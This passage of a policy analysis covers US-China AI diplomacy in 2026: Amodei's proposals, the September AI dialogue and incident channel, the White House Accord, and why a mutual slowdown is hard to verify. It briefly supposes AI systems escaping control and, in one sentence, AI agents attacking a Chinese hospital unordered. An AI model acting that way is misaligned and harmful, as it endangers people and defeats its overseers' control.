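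State media choose their experts, so agreement among three commentators tells us little about what Xi thinks. Ma's prediction was also partly wrong, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some of their training that summer. But the commentators had some basis for the link with containment. Amodei had asked for tighter chip controls in the same essay, and a Chinese reader could reasonably see those as the proposal most likely to happen.

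Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, also thought the wording did harm. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, he objected that Amodei had called China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" while hoping to negotiate with it. He cited a study which found that describing an adversary negatively makes the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. The study is one of the few pieces of experimental evidence about framing in the debate, though Falcucci concedes that it concerned the public and not the leaders who make the decisions.

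### The September summit and the White House accord

On 25 September, less than two weeks after Trump rejected a slowdown, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. According to the United States, both sides had agreed on that name. Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but The Express Tribune reported that the Chinese statement of 26 September used the plainer "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

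The two sides may use different names for the talks because they have different subjects in mind. Americans who say "superintelligence" usually mean a system that could escape control or decide a war. Chinese officials mostly treat AI as a technology for the whole economy, and under their name the talks could just as easily be about chips, standards or trade.

The incident channel is modest but useful. If agents like OpenAI's attacked a Chinese hospital, an American official could quickly explain that nobody had ordered it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their direct link in 1963 for similar reasons, while they were still enemies. Reports of accidents might also make each government more afraid of losing control, which is the change the KU Leuven model supports. The value of these reports depends on whether either government discloses incidents that embarrass it.

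On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. He vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The accord fits Johnson's view that companies can regulate themselves, but it does not address Karpf's objection.

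| What Amodei had proposed | What had come of it |
|---|---|
| Evaluators inside AI companies | Anthropic had begun working with them by November, OpenAI had promised to do the same, and the accord recommended similar steps |
| Limits on the pace of progress in democracies | In November Amodei was still proposing a speed limit, now as part of a new law |
| Sharing information about accidents with China | The two governments announced a reporting channel |
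| A ban on AI-made biological weapons, or a speed limit, agreed with China | Neither is among the results of the summit that Amodei praised in November |

The two governments planned another exchange by November, when Asia-Pacific leaders were due to meet at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. A judgment based only on the September announcements would miss anything the two governments settled later.

### What stood in the way

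Talk of an AI race did not prevent the kinds of cooperation that slow neither country down. A government can believe that whoever wins the AI race wins everything and still want a hotline for accidents, because using it wouldn't reduce the government's lead. The claim that race framing harms cooperation is more plausible for agreements that would slow a country down.

Such agreements are hard to verify. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground explosions because neither side could reliably detect the other's from a distance, and that SALT limited missiles because satellites could count them. Outsiders can't tell what the computers in a data centre are doing, and better algorithms will make the problem worse. Rendall and colleagues expect that people will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so inspectors could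 not find every project by looking for large data centres.

Distrust makes each doubtful case harder to settle. *Silly* (2026), a hostile blog post about Amodei, calls it "national suicide" to rely on China's word about AI weapons and asks how anyone would detect a violation in time. The Chinese commentators were just as sure that Americans would keep racing. In remarks quoted in the same post, Amodei said a shared speed limit would be "very difficult", also because faster AI is useful to armies. That incentive would remain even if both sides trusted the inspectors.

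Yet the September announcements probably left out a speed limit because Trump had already rejected a slowdown, not because of verification. His negotiators are unlikely to have asked China for a slowdown, so the two sides would have had no reason to argue about inspections. Race framing is one explanation for the unwillingness to slow down, and the one that Trump and Johnson gave. Other possible explanations are Trump's dislike of regulation and the money invested in AI, as they were when he postponed his executive order in May.

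The American half of Amodei's plan is a better way to tell these obstacles apart, because evaluators inside American companies could check a limit on those companies without Beijing's help. Fear of losing the lead, rather than the difficulty of inspecting China, therefore explains why Washington refused even that limit. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest, however, that a careful slowdown would leave most of the lead intact. None of the reported replies from Johnson, Bessent or Trump included an estimate of how much of the lead the United States would lose by slowing down.

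Lifland would deal with distrust by acting first. He wants the United States to pause AI research, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it safely could. By the arithmetic above, a complete pause could last about six months before China caught up, or longer if Chinese laboratories ran short of American work to copy. That is very little time to negotiate a treaty, since the first limits on Soviet and American missiles took more than two years of talks.

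Embedded evaluators might shorten the next attempt. An evaluator inside a laboratory can see things a satellite can't, such as whether the computers are training a new model and how much of the research AI is doing. China and the United States are unlikely to admit each other's inspectors soon. But Anthropic has begun trying the method at home, and negotiators will need to know whether it works before they can offer it to anyone else.
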